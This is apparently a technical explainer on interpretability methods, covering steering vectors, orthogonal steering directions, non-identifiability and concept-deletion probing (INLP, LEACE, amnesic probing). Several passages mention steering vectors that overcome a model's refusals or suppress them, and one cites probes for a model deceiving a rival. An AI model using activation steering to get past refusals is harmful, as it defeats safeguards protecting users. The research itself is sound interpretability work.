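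Averages can also hide differences between prompts. Braun found that some prompts respond in the opposite direction to the one intended, and that this happens less often when the activation differences used to compute a steering vector point in similar directions. Two vectors with the same average effect may work on different prompts, so the researcher should also check whether their effects correlate across prompts.

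If two vectors come from different contexts, A and B, each needs testing in both, because Lampinen and colleagues found that the effect of a single direction can change during a conversation. Even if A's vector works in A and B's works in B, either might fail in the other context.

### More than 800 orthogonal vectors for writing code

An experiment by Jacob Goldman-Wetzler in 2024 is an early example of orthogonal vectors with similar effects. He used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model with 2,048-dimensional activations. He started with an existing method that searches for vectors of a fixed length, here 7, that change a later layer's activations as much as possible. One of the vectors it found made the model answer in Python code when he added it at layer 8.

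He then trained a new vector to reproduce the layer-16 activations that the original vector caused, averaged over the tokens of a prompt. After each training step he removed the new vector's components along the original vector and every vector found so far. Repeating this gave 1,558 mutually orthogonal vectors before their lengths fell towards zero.

He judged the vectors mainly by reading the outputs on one prompt that the model normally refuses, and reported that the behaviour carried over to other prompts. He also measured how much the next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt differed from those under the original vector. The difference stayed close to zero for about 700 vectors and then became erratic. The outputs were mostly code up to vectors in the late 800s, some of it in other languages, such as JavaScript. After about vector 1,030 most were not code, and by 1,300 most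 were ordinary refusals.

The orthogonal vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When he shortened some of them to 7, the model refused, as it would without steering. Only the original worked at equal length, so by the procedure above the orthogonal vectors were not equivalent to it. He also did not report how often random vectors of length 20 make this model write code.

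Goldman-Wetzler suggested that the model might store common features several times so that it can combine them with many other features. He supported this with the probability measurements, in which coding seemed to have more equivalent vectors than rarer behaviours, such as answering as an alien species. But when he later read more of the outputs, he found about 800 working vectors for the rarer behaviours too. The number of vectors therefore seems more likely to depend on the model and the search method than on how common the concept is. He also suggested that the vectors push the model into states it never reaches in normal use, which would fit their unusual length.

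### Can one shared direction explain them?

A simpler explanation is that the model has one direction for code, u, and each of the 800 vectors has a small component along it. The squared cosines between u and a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 vectors can't all have a cosine with u above 1/√800, or about 0.035. At most 11 orthogonal vectors could each have a cosine of 0.3 with u.

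This limit depends on the vectors being almost exactly orthogonal. In 2,048 dimensions, 2,047 vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with u if their cosines with each other are 0.09. The cosines between vectors have to stay well below 0.001 for the limit of 0.035 to hold for 800 vectors. A projection after every training step should keep them that low.

A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.71 along u. If that is enough to make the model write code, several things follow:

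- A vector that points exactly along u should work at a length of about 0.7, a tenth of the original vector's length.
- If the 800 cosines are all equal, the sum of the 800 vectors points exactly along u, so the sum should work at that length too.
- A random vector of length 20 has a component along u with a standard deviation of 20/√2048, or 0.44. About one random vector in 18 should therefore exceed 0.71 and make the model write code.

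These would be easy to test. Goldman-Wetzler also steered with averages of the vectors, and some of those results already count against the simplest version of the explanation. The average of 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 has the same component along u as a typical one of them, but its length is only 20/√20, or about 4.5.

| Vector added | Length | Component along u | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
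| One orthogonal vector | 20 | 0.71 | Code |
| The same vector, shortened | 7 | 0.25 | Refusal |
| Average of the first 20 | 4.5 | 0.71 | Refusal |
| Average, scaled back up | 20 | 3.2 | Code |

If only the component along u mattered, the third row would show code, as the first does. The earliest vectors could have cosines with u above 0.035, but that would make the refusal harder to explain. So the rest of the vector's length also matters, at least on a prompt where steering must first overcome a refusal.

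Gao and colleagues found something similar in a more controlled experiment with 100 concepts and two models, Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. For each test prompt, they measured how the activation changed when they added an instruction to express the concept. They split the steering vector into a part along this change and a part orthogonal to it, then shrank the orthogonal part in steps. In the Gemma results they show, the more of it they removed, the stronger the steering had to be before the concept appeared, and the longer the text stayed coherent. The part orthogonal to the apparent concept direction therefore affects steering. However, shrinking it also shortens the whole vector, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect comes from the orthogonal part's direction or from the change in length.

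The limit on cosines is restrictive only for large sets of vectors. Two orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 0.71 with a shared direction, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) have with (1, 1). If there are only two contexts to compare, a shared component is therefore the first explanation to test. The simplest test is to steer with the sum of the two vectors, scaled to the length of each. If both vectors work through a shared component, the sum should be up to 1.4 times as effective as either vector alone.

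If two small enough pushes both raise the same score on a prompt, they both have a positive component along a shared direction, the gradient of that score with respect to the activation. Cases where the effect appears only at large strengths are harder.

### Later layers that bring different pushes together

The rival explanation is that the layers between 8 and 16 turn different inputs into nearly the same activation. These layers are nonlinear, so orthogonal inputs need not give orthogonal outputs. Goldman-Wetzler also searched specifically for orthogonal inputs that produce nearly the same activation.

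A reader of his results tested this explanation with the published vectors and a new prompt about feeding a cat. They added the coding vectors one at a time at layer 8 and compared the resulting layer-16 activations. The activations produced by the first vector had high cosines with those produced by the others, though the cosines were lower for the last vectors, which also produced code less reliably. With randomly initialised vectors, the cosines were quite low.

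This supports the claim that the pushes converge, and the new prompt shows that they don't converge only on the training text. But a shared direction would also make the pushes converge, and this result doesn't rule one out. Subtracting the unsteered activation would make the comparison cleaner, because the cosines between whole activations include the prompt's own contribution.

A nonlinear layer could produce the averaging results without any shared direction. Suppose its response depends on the length of the added vector's component in some 800-dimensional subspace. It could then respond to each of 800 orthogonal vectors of length 20 and to their rescaled average, but not to vectors of length 7 or 4.5. This function is artificial, but it is easy to distinguish from a shared direction by reversing a vector's sign. Because −v has the same length as v, it would produce code equally well under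 this function, whereas it would push the model away from code if the vectors worked through a shared direction.

Trained steering vectors provide better evidence of convergence. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a separate vector for each layer that improves a model's mathematics when added at that layer alone. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the layer-0 vector raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3 to 35.1 per cent, and the layer-20 vector raised it to 36.6 per cent.

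They then followed the push from the layer-0 vector through the network. At layer 20, its average cosine with the layer-20 vector was 0.03, partly because the push varies between tokens. Its average cosine with its own mean was 0.35, so the mean push had a cosine of roughly 0.03/0.35, or 0.09, with the layer-20 vector. That is still low for two interventions that raise accuracy by nearly the same amount. But at the final layer, the average pushes from all starting layers except the last had pairwise cosines of at least 0.75.

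Because of the 2024 experiment, Sinii and colleagues also trained vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the original ones. Neither matched the original's performance. They conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, since training can miss a vector that exists. Still, the result suggests that a good orthogonal substitute isn't always easy to find, even by training directly for the behaviour.

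### The 2026 non-identifiability study

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue more broadly that a steering vector can't be recovered uniquely from a model's behaviour, because infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect.

The argument uses the Jacobian J, the matrix that gives the change in the model's output scores for a small change in the activation. If n is a direction with Jn = 0, then steering with v and with v + n has the same effect, to a first approximation. If n is also orthogonal to v and has the same length, then v + n and v − n are orthogonal to each other, and both steer as v does, to the same approximation. Their shared component is v, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

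The argument is correct if such directions exist, which is hard to establish. The output has more entries than the activation has dimensions, so J may not have any exact null directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of null directions from how little activations vary along most directions, which is a different property. They acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two properties coincide. The estimate comes from 200 prompts. If each prompt supplied one activation, at most 199 directions could show any variation, so more than 90 per cent of the directions in a 2,048-dimensional space would show none, regardless of the model.

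#### The design and the results

They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a mean-difference vector v from 50 pairs of prompts and steered at the middle layer. Separate pretrained classifiers then scored the outputs for the trait. They compared conditions using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible.

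In the first experiment, they added a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to v and compared the outputs on 100 test prompts with those from v alone. Over ten random vectors, the average d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. If the outputs were independent, two identical conditions with 100 prompts each would give an average absolute d of about 0.11 by chance. The random vector therefore had almost no detectable effect on the scores.

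In the second, they compared v with the first principal component, which comes from another recipe and is the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and d between the two vectors' effects was at most 0.25 in absolute value. In the most surprising case, sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19.

#### What the experiments support

The first experiment steered with v plus a perturbation, not with a vector orthogonal to v. The cosine between v and this sum depends on v's length. It is 0.71 if v has length 1 and 0.99 if v has length 7. A difference between average activations with thousands of coordinates can easily be several units long, in which case the two conditions used nearly the same vector.

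They also tried an orthogonal perturbation as long as v itself and measured how far it moved the model's next-token scores. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding the orthogonal vector moved them another 40.9. Across the five traits, the second distance was 85 to 105 per cent of the first in Qwen and 54 to 84 per cent in Llama, so these orthogonal vectors are not null directions.

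Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the distance between v and v plus the orthogonal vector was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between v and a random vector of the same length. They take this as evidence that orthogonal perturbations are less disruptive. But replacing v with a random vector both removes v's effect and adds the random vector's. If the two effects are unrelated, their sizes combine as in Pythagoras's theorem. For formality in Qwen this gives √(43.7² + 40.9²), or 59.9, compared with a measured 57.8. The same calculation comes within 15 per cent of the measured distance in all ten cases. We would therefore expect a ratio below 1 if the orthogonal vector were just another random vector.

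The comparison of the two recipes does involve vectors that point in very different directions, but it gives only the difference between their effects, with no unsteered baseline. A separate sweep includes strength zero, but only for v and v plus a perturbation. A small d could therefore mean that the two vectors, which have a cosine of −0.54, produce the same large change in sentiment, or that both do very little. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the same recipe could have returned a vector with a cosine of 0.54. Steering with both signs would have been informative, because a direction that controls sentiment should have the opposite effect when reversed.

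With 100 independent prompts per condition, the 90 per cent interval around a measured d extends 0.23 either way, so even a measured difference of zero could not establish equivalence within a margin of 0.2. Establishing it with a measured difference of zero would take about 135 prompts per condition. The margin may also be large relative to the steering effect. If v changed a score by only 0.3 standard deviations, a difference of 0.2 would be two-thirds of the effect.

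Two of the ten comparisons between recipes exceed the margin anyway, at 0.23 and 0.25. When the researchers tried 50 random perturbations for each trait and model, the average exceeded 0.2 in three of ten cases, which they described as small effects. In a test on several kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to the higher variance of the classifiers' scores for these traits, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so a higher variance would make d smaller for the same difference in averages.

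The study provides weak evidence that vectors from different recipes steer the model equally well. Stronger evidence would require repeating the comparison with vectors of equal length and an unsteered baseline.

### When orthogonal vectors have separate effects

Vectors for different concepts often have separate effects when they are nearly orthogonal. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that vectors for output language, conciseness and suppressing refusals are close to orthogonal, and that researchers can add them together without one overwriting another. A low cosine alone wouldn't guarantee this, because a later layer that sums two coordinates responds the same way to a change along either one.

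Cosines between individual examples are an even poorer guide to steering. For pairs of prompts, Gao and colleagues measured the cosine between the two activation differences for a concept, and the gap in how strongly each prompt had to be steered before the concept appeared. The correlation between the two measures was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero. Activation differences from single prompts are noisy, so this result doesn't carry over directly to concept vectors averaged over hundreds of examples.

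Whether a steering match is enough evidence also depends on what the researcher wants to do. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests that steering may require only the right subspace for a concept, while editing a piece of knowledge requires its individual components. If two orthogonal vectors pass the comparison above in both contexts, a researcher can steer with either one, but needs more evidence to say which direction the model uses.

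## Testing whether the model depends on the remaining directions

Steering shows how a vector can change a model's output, but not whether the model relies on that direction when it runs normally. To test this, researchers delete the direction and check whether the model gets worse at a task that needs the concept. The results are easy to misread because the concept usually stays readable after one deletion, and deleting enough directions of any kind damages a model.

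### The deletion test in order

1. Pick a task that needs the concept and that the model does well, and record the model's accuracy. Fit a probe for the concept at one layer.
2. Delete the direction or directions in question from the activations at that layer.
3. Train a fresh probe on the edited activations and score it on held-out texts. This is the refit test.
4. Run the model with the deletion in place and measure its accuracy on the task.
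5. Run it again several times with the same number of random directions deleted instead.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for different numbers of directions, and plot the loss from the chosen directions next to the loss from the random ones.

Jiang expresses the loss in accuracy as (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance), so 0 means no loss and 1 means accuracy has fallen to chance. This makes tasks with different numbers of classes easier to compare.

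The random directions should match the chosen ones in number and variance, because deleting a direction along which activations hardly vary changes very little. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions per probe and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to the probe direction's. Across 32 combinations of model and task, deleting one of these lowered task performance by at most 0.004 on average, so variance alone doesn't explain the damage from deleting some probe directions.

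The probe and the deletion must also act on the same vector. Standard code for Mamba, a type of language model, returns a block's input and output separately, and the activation is their sum. Jiang found that the input alone differs from the activation by 31 per cent of its length in the middle of the network, and by over 90 per cent at either end.

A plain projection sets the component along the deleted direction to zero. If that component averages 50, activations move by 50 on average, which could disrupt later layers whether or not they use the concept. Setting the component to its average value avoids this shift, and the LEACE formula does so automatically.

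### Amnesic probing

The test comes from *Amnesic Probing* (2021), in which Elazar and colleagues deleted six linguistic properties, one at a time, from the last layer of BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words. They measured how often BERT still predicted the right word after each deletion. In the main experiment, BERT could see the words it was predicting, and it got 94 per cent right before any deletion.

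A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. When INLP deleted 36 directions to remove this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly, from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. With the words hidden, the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy by about one point. But deleting coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) with the words visible lowered accuracy to 62 per cent, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 90. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was not significantly correlated with the loss in word-prediction accuracy, although six properties are too few to show much.

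The researchers also tested whether deleting a property removed other useful information. They gave the property back to the model, as an extra vector for each label, and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy returns to normal, losing the property is enough to explain the earlier drop. Accuracy recovered for part of speech. For grammatical relations, such as subject and object, it reached only 74 per cent, so the deletion had removed other useful information too. INLP had deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in that case.

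Later layers can rebuild a property deleted at an earlier layer. When the researchers deleted coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, newly trained probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Refitting a probe only at the edited layer would not reveal this recovery. *LEACE* proposes deleting the concept at every layer in turn for this kind of experiment.

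### Repeating the test with fewer deletions

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* repeated three of these experiments with methods that delete differences between class means. These methods removed 41, 45 and 12 directions, one per class, while INLP removed 779, 765 and 240. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words after each deletion, then its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions. With nothing deleted, accuracy was 94.1 per cent.

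| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean Projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With Mean Projection and LEACE, removing the chosen directions lowered accuracy much more than removing random ones in all three cases, and removing random ones barely lowered it. BERT therefore does seem to depend on these properties, but much less than the INLP results suggest. Deleting grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 85 points with INLP, 15 with Mean Projection and 7 with LEACE. Giving the labels back after the smaller deletions made by Mean Projection or LEACE restored accuracy to about 97 per cent.

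Mean Projection and LEACE both aim to make the class means equal, and fresh probes did equally badly after both (14.3 per cent, where always guessing the most common relation gets 11.4). LEACE changes the activations less, so the larger drop after Mean Projection (15 points, against 7 after LEACE) probably comes from other information that Mean Projection removed. The drop after LEACE is therefore the better estimate of how much BERT depends on the linearly readable part of the property.

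Random deletions did more damage than INLP in two of the three cases, and the researchers conclude that INLP's results there can't support a causal claim. But the control was probably unfair to INLP. BERT's representations have 768 dimensions, so 779 random directions span the whole space, and deleting them leaves nothing. The resulting score of 4.7 per cent is presumably what BERT gets by always giving the same answer. INLP's directions overlap, and in a second set of runs, on masked words, the researchers found that deleting 738 of them lowered the rank of the data by only 425. A fair control has to delete as many dimensions as INLP actually deletes, which can be far fewer than the number of directions it collects.

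The results come from a single run per condition on one model. Most of the gaps are far too large for that to matter, but the difference between LEACE and its control on coarse part of speech is only 4 points.

### When deleting the answer changes nothing

With few classes, the opposite problem can occur, and deleting even the right information has no effect. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) showed this on a task where the features that determine the answer are known exactly. The model reads two sentences that differ in one noun phrase and decides whether the first implies the second. "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I did not see a dog" does not imply "I did not see an animal". The answer depends only on how the two nouns relate and on whether the context reverses the direction of the inference, as negation does.

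They used INLP on the last layer of five models to delete each feature, then both together, and finally the correct answer. The table shows results for the two models that did the task well, with about 80 per cent accuracy before any deletion.

| Deleted | First model: change in accuracy | Second model: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the nouns | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Direction of inference | −0.1 | 0.0 |
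| Both features | +0.3 | −1.7 |
| The correct answer | −1.6 | −16.5 |

These deletions lowered the accuracy of newly trained probes by 25 to 50 points but barely changed the models' task performance. Rozanova and colleagues conclude that an unchanged task score is not evidence that a model ignores a feature. If it were, these results would imply that neither model uses the two features that determine the answer, and that the first hardly uses the answer itself. They suspect that INLP removes too little when a concept has two or three classes and the activation has hundreds of dimensions. Random controls can't reveal this problem, because deleting a few random directions has no effect either.

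Deleting too few directions can't be the whole explanation, because one deletion per independent class difference is enough for a linear reader. In the first model, a fresh probe's accuracy at reading the correct answer fell from 78 to 41 per cent after the deletion, yet the model still answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly. Rozanova and colleagues describe the part of the model that follows the deletion as linear. If it is, it works more or less as a linear probe, and a fresh probe should have been able to do about as well. Either the fresh probe was badly fitted or that part of the model is not linear. The models are from the RoBERTa family, whose standard classification head contains a nonlinear step, so it could recover information that a linear probe misses.

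Deleting the answer from the last layer is a useful positive control. The model must represent its answer there in some form, so if it still gives the same answer after the deletion, the test would probably also fail to detect reliance on anything else.

Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse intervention, which they call mnestic probing. They kept only the directions that INLP found, adding them back one round at a time and tracking accuracy. Accuracy rose steeply with the directions for the correct answer or for both features together, and nearly as steeply with those for the noun relation. With the directions for the direction of inference, it rose little faster than with random directions. These results fit the known structure of the task better than the results of deleting the INLP directions.

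The reverse test measures whether the kept directions are enough for the task, not whether the model needs them. Accuracy also tends to rise as dimensions are added back, whatever they contain, so this test needs random controls too. A single random control would have been misleading in this experiment, because as few as three random directions sometimes gave full accuracy and sometimes left the model far below it.

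### Jiang's experiments on networks that track a state

Jiang ran the whole sequence, including the refit test, on small networks trained from scratch. There were three tasks, each with one label per position in the sequence:

- **Parity.** The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the label is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- **S₃.** The input is a series of rearrangements of three objects, each one a swap or a rotation, and the label is the resulting order, one of six.
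- **Dyck.** The input is a string of brackets of two kinds, and the label is the number of brackets currently open, from 0 to 10.

Jiang trained 60 networks, each with four layers and 128-dimensional activations. They covered five architectures: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), and two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU). Jiang used four random seeds for each architecture.

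#### One deletion

In 58 of the 60 networks, a fresh probe matched the first one. The two exceptions were Mamba networks on Parity, and the fresh probe was much worse in only one of them. The deletion's effect on the networks' accuracy varied by task. On Dyck, the transformer lost close to a third of its task accuracy, though a fresh probe still read the depth perfectly. On Parity and S₃, the main text reports a loss of at most 4.9 per cent for every architecture. But an appendix reports that deleting one direction on Parity led to losses of 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer, and Jiang doesn't explain the difference.

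Neither outcome shows whether a network depends on the concept. If h = (y, y), deleting one coordinate harms a later layer only if that layer reads the deleted coordinate, but the label y can still be read from the other coordinate in either case.

#### Many deletions

Jiang then ran INLP until probe accuracy fell to chance or 100 directions had been removed. The table gives the range across the five architectures, with results for each averaged over four seeds.

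| Task | Directions deleted | Fresh probe afterwards | Chance | Share of the task lost | Share lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 66–100 | 51–86% | 50% | 0.46–0.97 | 0.00–0.02 |
| S₃ | 77–100 | 18–56% | 17% | 0.85–0.98 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Dyck | 100 | 31–45% | 9% | 0.70–0.93 | 0.31–0.64 |

In nine of the ten combinations of architecture and task on Parity and S₃, deleting the directions removed between 0.78 and 0.98 of the networks' task performance, while random deletions removed at most 0.039. Jiang concludes that the networks depend on representations that had seemed irrelevant when only one direction was deleted. The contrast with the random deletions is strong evidence that these directions matter, but it is less clear how much it shows about the concept.

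Twelve of the 15 combinations reached the limit of 100 directions in at least some runs. In the most striking case, the LSTM on Parity, a fresh probe could still read parity with 86 per cent accuracy on average after 100 deletions, but the networks had lost 0.97 of their task performance. The networks therefore failed because the deletions removed the particular directions that their remaining computation uses, not because parity had become unreadable.

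On Dyck, 100 deletions leave only 28 of the 128 dimensions, and deleting 100 random directions does serious damage. Jiang therefore compares the networks after 32 deletions. The transformer then lost 0.83 of the task, Mamba 0.56 and Mamba-2 0.67, while their random controls lost less than 0.04. The LSTM and GRU lost 0.57 and 0.73, but their controls lost 0.28 and 0.14, so the evidence for them is weaker.

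Results also varied widely between seeds. Mamba's loss on Parity averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.40. In one of the four Mamba networks, INLP reached chance after 23 deletions (a fresh probe scored 51.4 per cent), and the network still did the task as well as before. This was the only case in which the deletion passed the refit test without hurting task performance.

This case resembles the first model of Rozanova and colleagues and may have a similar explanation. Jiang made the deletion at the last of the four layers. In Jiang's larger Mamba, only a normalisation step and the output layer follow the last block. If the small Mamba has the same layout, its output layer is nearly a linear probe for parity, and it still worked after the deletion, when a freshly trained probe did not. The fresh probe may have missed a signal that survived along a direction with very little variance,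 since a penalty on large weights makes such signals hard to use. The normalisation step may also have let through a nonlinear signal. Jiang trained small neural networks as probes but reports their results only for activations without deletions.

#### Pretrained models

Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained language models with 768-dimensional activations, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Jiang fine-tuned each model on the tasks, then deleted up to 256 directions. On Parity, Pythia lost 0.71 of its task performance (standard deviation 0.35 across seeds) and Mamba lost 0.89. Deleting random directions reduced performance by only 0.02 for Pythia and 0.01 for Mamba. Newly trained probes still scored 54 per cent for Pythia and 64 per cent for Mamba. On Dyck, Pythia lost 0.92, but deleting random directions also reduced its performance by 0.42.

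In these models, the layer where a probe read the concept best was not the layer where deleting the probe's direction reduced task performance most. On Dyck, a probe at Mamba's last layer had 99 per cent accuracy, but deleting its direction there reduced task performance by only 0.7 per cent. The same kind of deletion four layers earlier reduced it by 46 per cent. A researcher who chooses the layer with the best probe, as many do, could therefore pick a layer where deletion has almost no effect.

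### What 66 deletions do not show

By the equal-means theorem, deleting one direction, the mean difference, is enough for Parity, while S₃ needs at most five deletions and Dyck at most ten. The 66 to 100 rounds that INLP took on Parity therefore do not show that the networks hold 66 to 100 copies of the parity bit. Jiang writes that 768 dimensions hold the concept "far more redundantly" than 128 do, but we would also expect a longer run if the larger activations simply had more directions with different amounts of noise.

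The random controls on Parity point to one very strong signal. Deleting 100 random directions out of 128 barely reduced the networks' accuracy. If the noise is equal in every direction, d' along the direction that the output layer reads falls to about √(28/128), or 47 per cent, of its original value after such a deletion. A d' of 10 would fall to 4.7, which still allows 99 per cent accuracy. Jiang also reports that a few directions account for most of the variance at the last layer on Parity. A signal that strong takes many rounds of INLP to remove, even if it lies along a single direction.

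Jiang deleted directions at the last layer of some networks. If only normalisation and an output layer follow that layer, the choice between "odd" and "even" depends on a single direction in the activation, apart from the activation's overall size. Deleting that direction would force the network to give the same answer every time. A large loss after 66 deletions is therefore compatible with a network that uses only one of the 66 directions.

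Jiang did not try Mean Projection or LEACE. The missing experiment would delete the mean difference, estimated on separate sequences, at the same layers, and then repeat the refit test, the task and the random controls. It has three possible outcomes on Parity:

- The fresh probe falls to chance and the network loses most of the task. One direction then accounts for both readability and use, and the long INLP runs came from the method. This is the likely result at the last layer, where the network's own output is nearly linear.
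- The fresh probe falls to chance but the network keeps working. It then gets parity from the activation in a nonlinear form, or from later layers that rebuild it, and INLP's large losses came at least partly from other information in the deleted directions.
- The fresh probe recovers. The mean difference may have been estimated badly, or it may point in different directions at different positions in the sequence, so that deleting the average difference leaves parity readable at each position.

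Sampling error should be easy to recognise here. Jiang's hardest case has 128 dimensions and 64,000 training positions, for which the earlier formula gives a remaining d' of about 0.09, or 52 per cent accuracy. Positions from the same sequence are not independent, so the real accuracy could be several points higher, but it would still be far below the 100 per cent that fresh probes reached after one INLP deletion. Probing each position separately would test the other explanation.

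The 2025 comparison on BERT suggests how this test might turn out. Deleting 12 directions for coarse part of speech left a linear probe no better than always guessing the most common label. BERT lost 4 to 7 points, compared with 21 after INLP's 240 deletions.

### Readings for each pair of outcomes

In the table, "task drops" means that task performance falls clearly more than it does after random deletions of the same rank and similar variance. If the random deletions also seriously reduce performance, as on Dyck, the table's interpretations don't apply unless the comparison uses fewer directions.

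The table concerns reliance on a concept, but when two contexts, A and B, give nearly orthogonal concept vectors, a researcher may also want to know whether the model relies on a particular direction. If deleting A's vector in context B reduces task performance more than deleting random directions does, the model still relies on that direction in B, even if a newly trained probe can still recover the concept and the cosine between the two vectors is zero. If deleting A's vector doesn't reduce performance, the model may use another direction or be able to use several. Deleting both vectors together would help to distinguish these cases.

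| Fresh probe | Task | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Drops | The model relies on the deleted directions, but the deletion did not remove the concept. The loss does not show that the model needs it. | One deletion on Dyck, and 100 deletions from the LSTM on Parity (Jiang) |
| Recovers | Does not drop | The model may be reading the concept from what remains. The result is no evidence for or against reliance on it. | One deletion on S₃ (Jiang) |
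| At chance | Drops | The model depends on something that the deletion removed, either the concept or information correlated with it. The case for the concept is stronger if the deletion was small and giving the labels back restores the task. | Mean Projection and LEACE on part of speech (*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*) |
| At chance | Does not drop | The model may not use the concept at this layer. It may also read it nonlinearly or rebuild it later, or the fresh probe may have missed it. Deleting the model's answer as a positive control shows whether the test could have detected reliance. | Phrase boundaries (*Amnesic Probing*), and the noun relation (Rozanova and colleagues) |

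## Judging a low cosine from start to finish

Steering and deletion tests need many runs of the model, while several other checks need only stored activations. A researcher with a low cosine between contexts A and B can start with the cheap checks and stop once the claim at issue has an answer:

1. Compute both vectors by the same recipe, as mean differences. Decide whether the claim concerns the class means, the best direction for reading the concept, or the model's use of it.
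2. Estimate the reliability of each vector and correct the cosine for it. If either reliability is close to chance, stop and collect more examples.
3. Compute the cosine between vectors from two datasets within one context, as a baseline for the choice of examples.
4. Score A's vector in B, next to a fresh probe fitted in B.
5. Fit one probe on both contexts together and score it in each. A direction that reads the concept in both is a common reader.
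6. Steer with both vectors in both contexts.
7. Delete directions, with the refit test and matched random controls.

### A worked case

Suppose a model has d = 4096, noise of variance 1 in every direction, and 2,000 examples in each context, half of them with the concept. The true mean differences for contexts A and B share a component of length 2. Each also has a component of length 4 that is specific to its context and orthogonal to the other components. In the three directions where the differences are nonzero, δ_A = (2, 4, 0) and δ_B = (2, 0, 4). Both have length √20 ≈ 4.47, and their dot product is 4, so the true cosine is 4/20 = 0.20.

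The researcher has only estimates of the two vectors. The sampling formula gives a reliability of 20/(20 + 8.19), or 0.71, in each context, so the observed cosine is about 0.14, give or take 0.01. Correcting for sampling error by dividing by 0.71 gives 0.20, so it explains very little of the gap between 0.14 and 1.

Suppose the researcher also has a second dataset for context A, and the vector from it has a corrected cosine of 0.9 with the vector from the first. Then the choice of examples can't explain the 0.20 either.

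The next table gives each direction's accuracy, with a threshold midway between the classes. The figures in brackets are for vectors estimated from the 2,000 examples and tested on new ones.

| Direction | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|
| A's mean difference | 99% (97%) | 67% (65%) |
| B's mean difference | 67% (65%) | 99% (97%) |
| Sum of the two | 96% (93%) | 96% (93%) |

The concept can be read well in both contexts from the sum of A's and B's vectors, but only poorly in B from A's vector alone. A researcher who stopped after testing A's vector in B would probably report that the concept had moved to a different direction.

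### Fixed probes and fresh probes

A poor score in B can come from the threshold alone. If B shifts every activation along A's direction, the classes may be as far apart as before but both on the same side of the old threshold. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a likely case, in models trained to play personas with the beliefs of an earlier era. A probe carried over from the original model gave low scores. After its scores were recalibrated on the trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, with its direction unchanged, the shift being tested for appeared for all 15 personas. AUROC avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

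A fresh probe shows whether the concept is still readable in B, but it can also differ from the old probe for reasons unrelated to the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compared versions of an instruction under which a model often deceives a rival. Two versions led to deception rates of 80.3 and 80.5 per cent, yet the probes refitted for each had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080 on the trials with the rival. A single probe, fitted on one version and kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1 on the other 14 versions.

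The same study warns that a fixed probe isn't necessarily the better measurement. Testing a fixed probe shows whether that probe still works, but finding out whether any probe works requires training a new one. The worked case follows the same pattern as a result in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), where probes for whether a model's answer is correct did badly on kinds of data they had not seen, but probes trained and tested on each kind separately still did well.

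If the fresh probe does badly too, the texts in B may contain less information about the concept. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives an example in which the share of variance a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. You can't tell from the score alone whether the representation is worse or the data is less informative.

### The common-reader formula

Let the two mean differences have the same length D and a cosine of c, with noise of variance 1 in every direction. The direction that bisects the angle between them is their sum, δ_A + δ_B, and its squared length is

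D² + D² + 2cD² = 2D²(1 + c)

The separation d' in context A is the dot product of δ_A with this sum, divided by the sum's length. The dot product is D² + cD² = D²(1 + c), so

d' = D²(1 + c) / (D√(2(1 + c))) = D·√((1 + c)/2)

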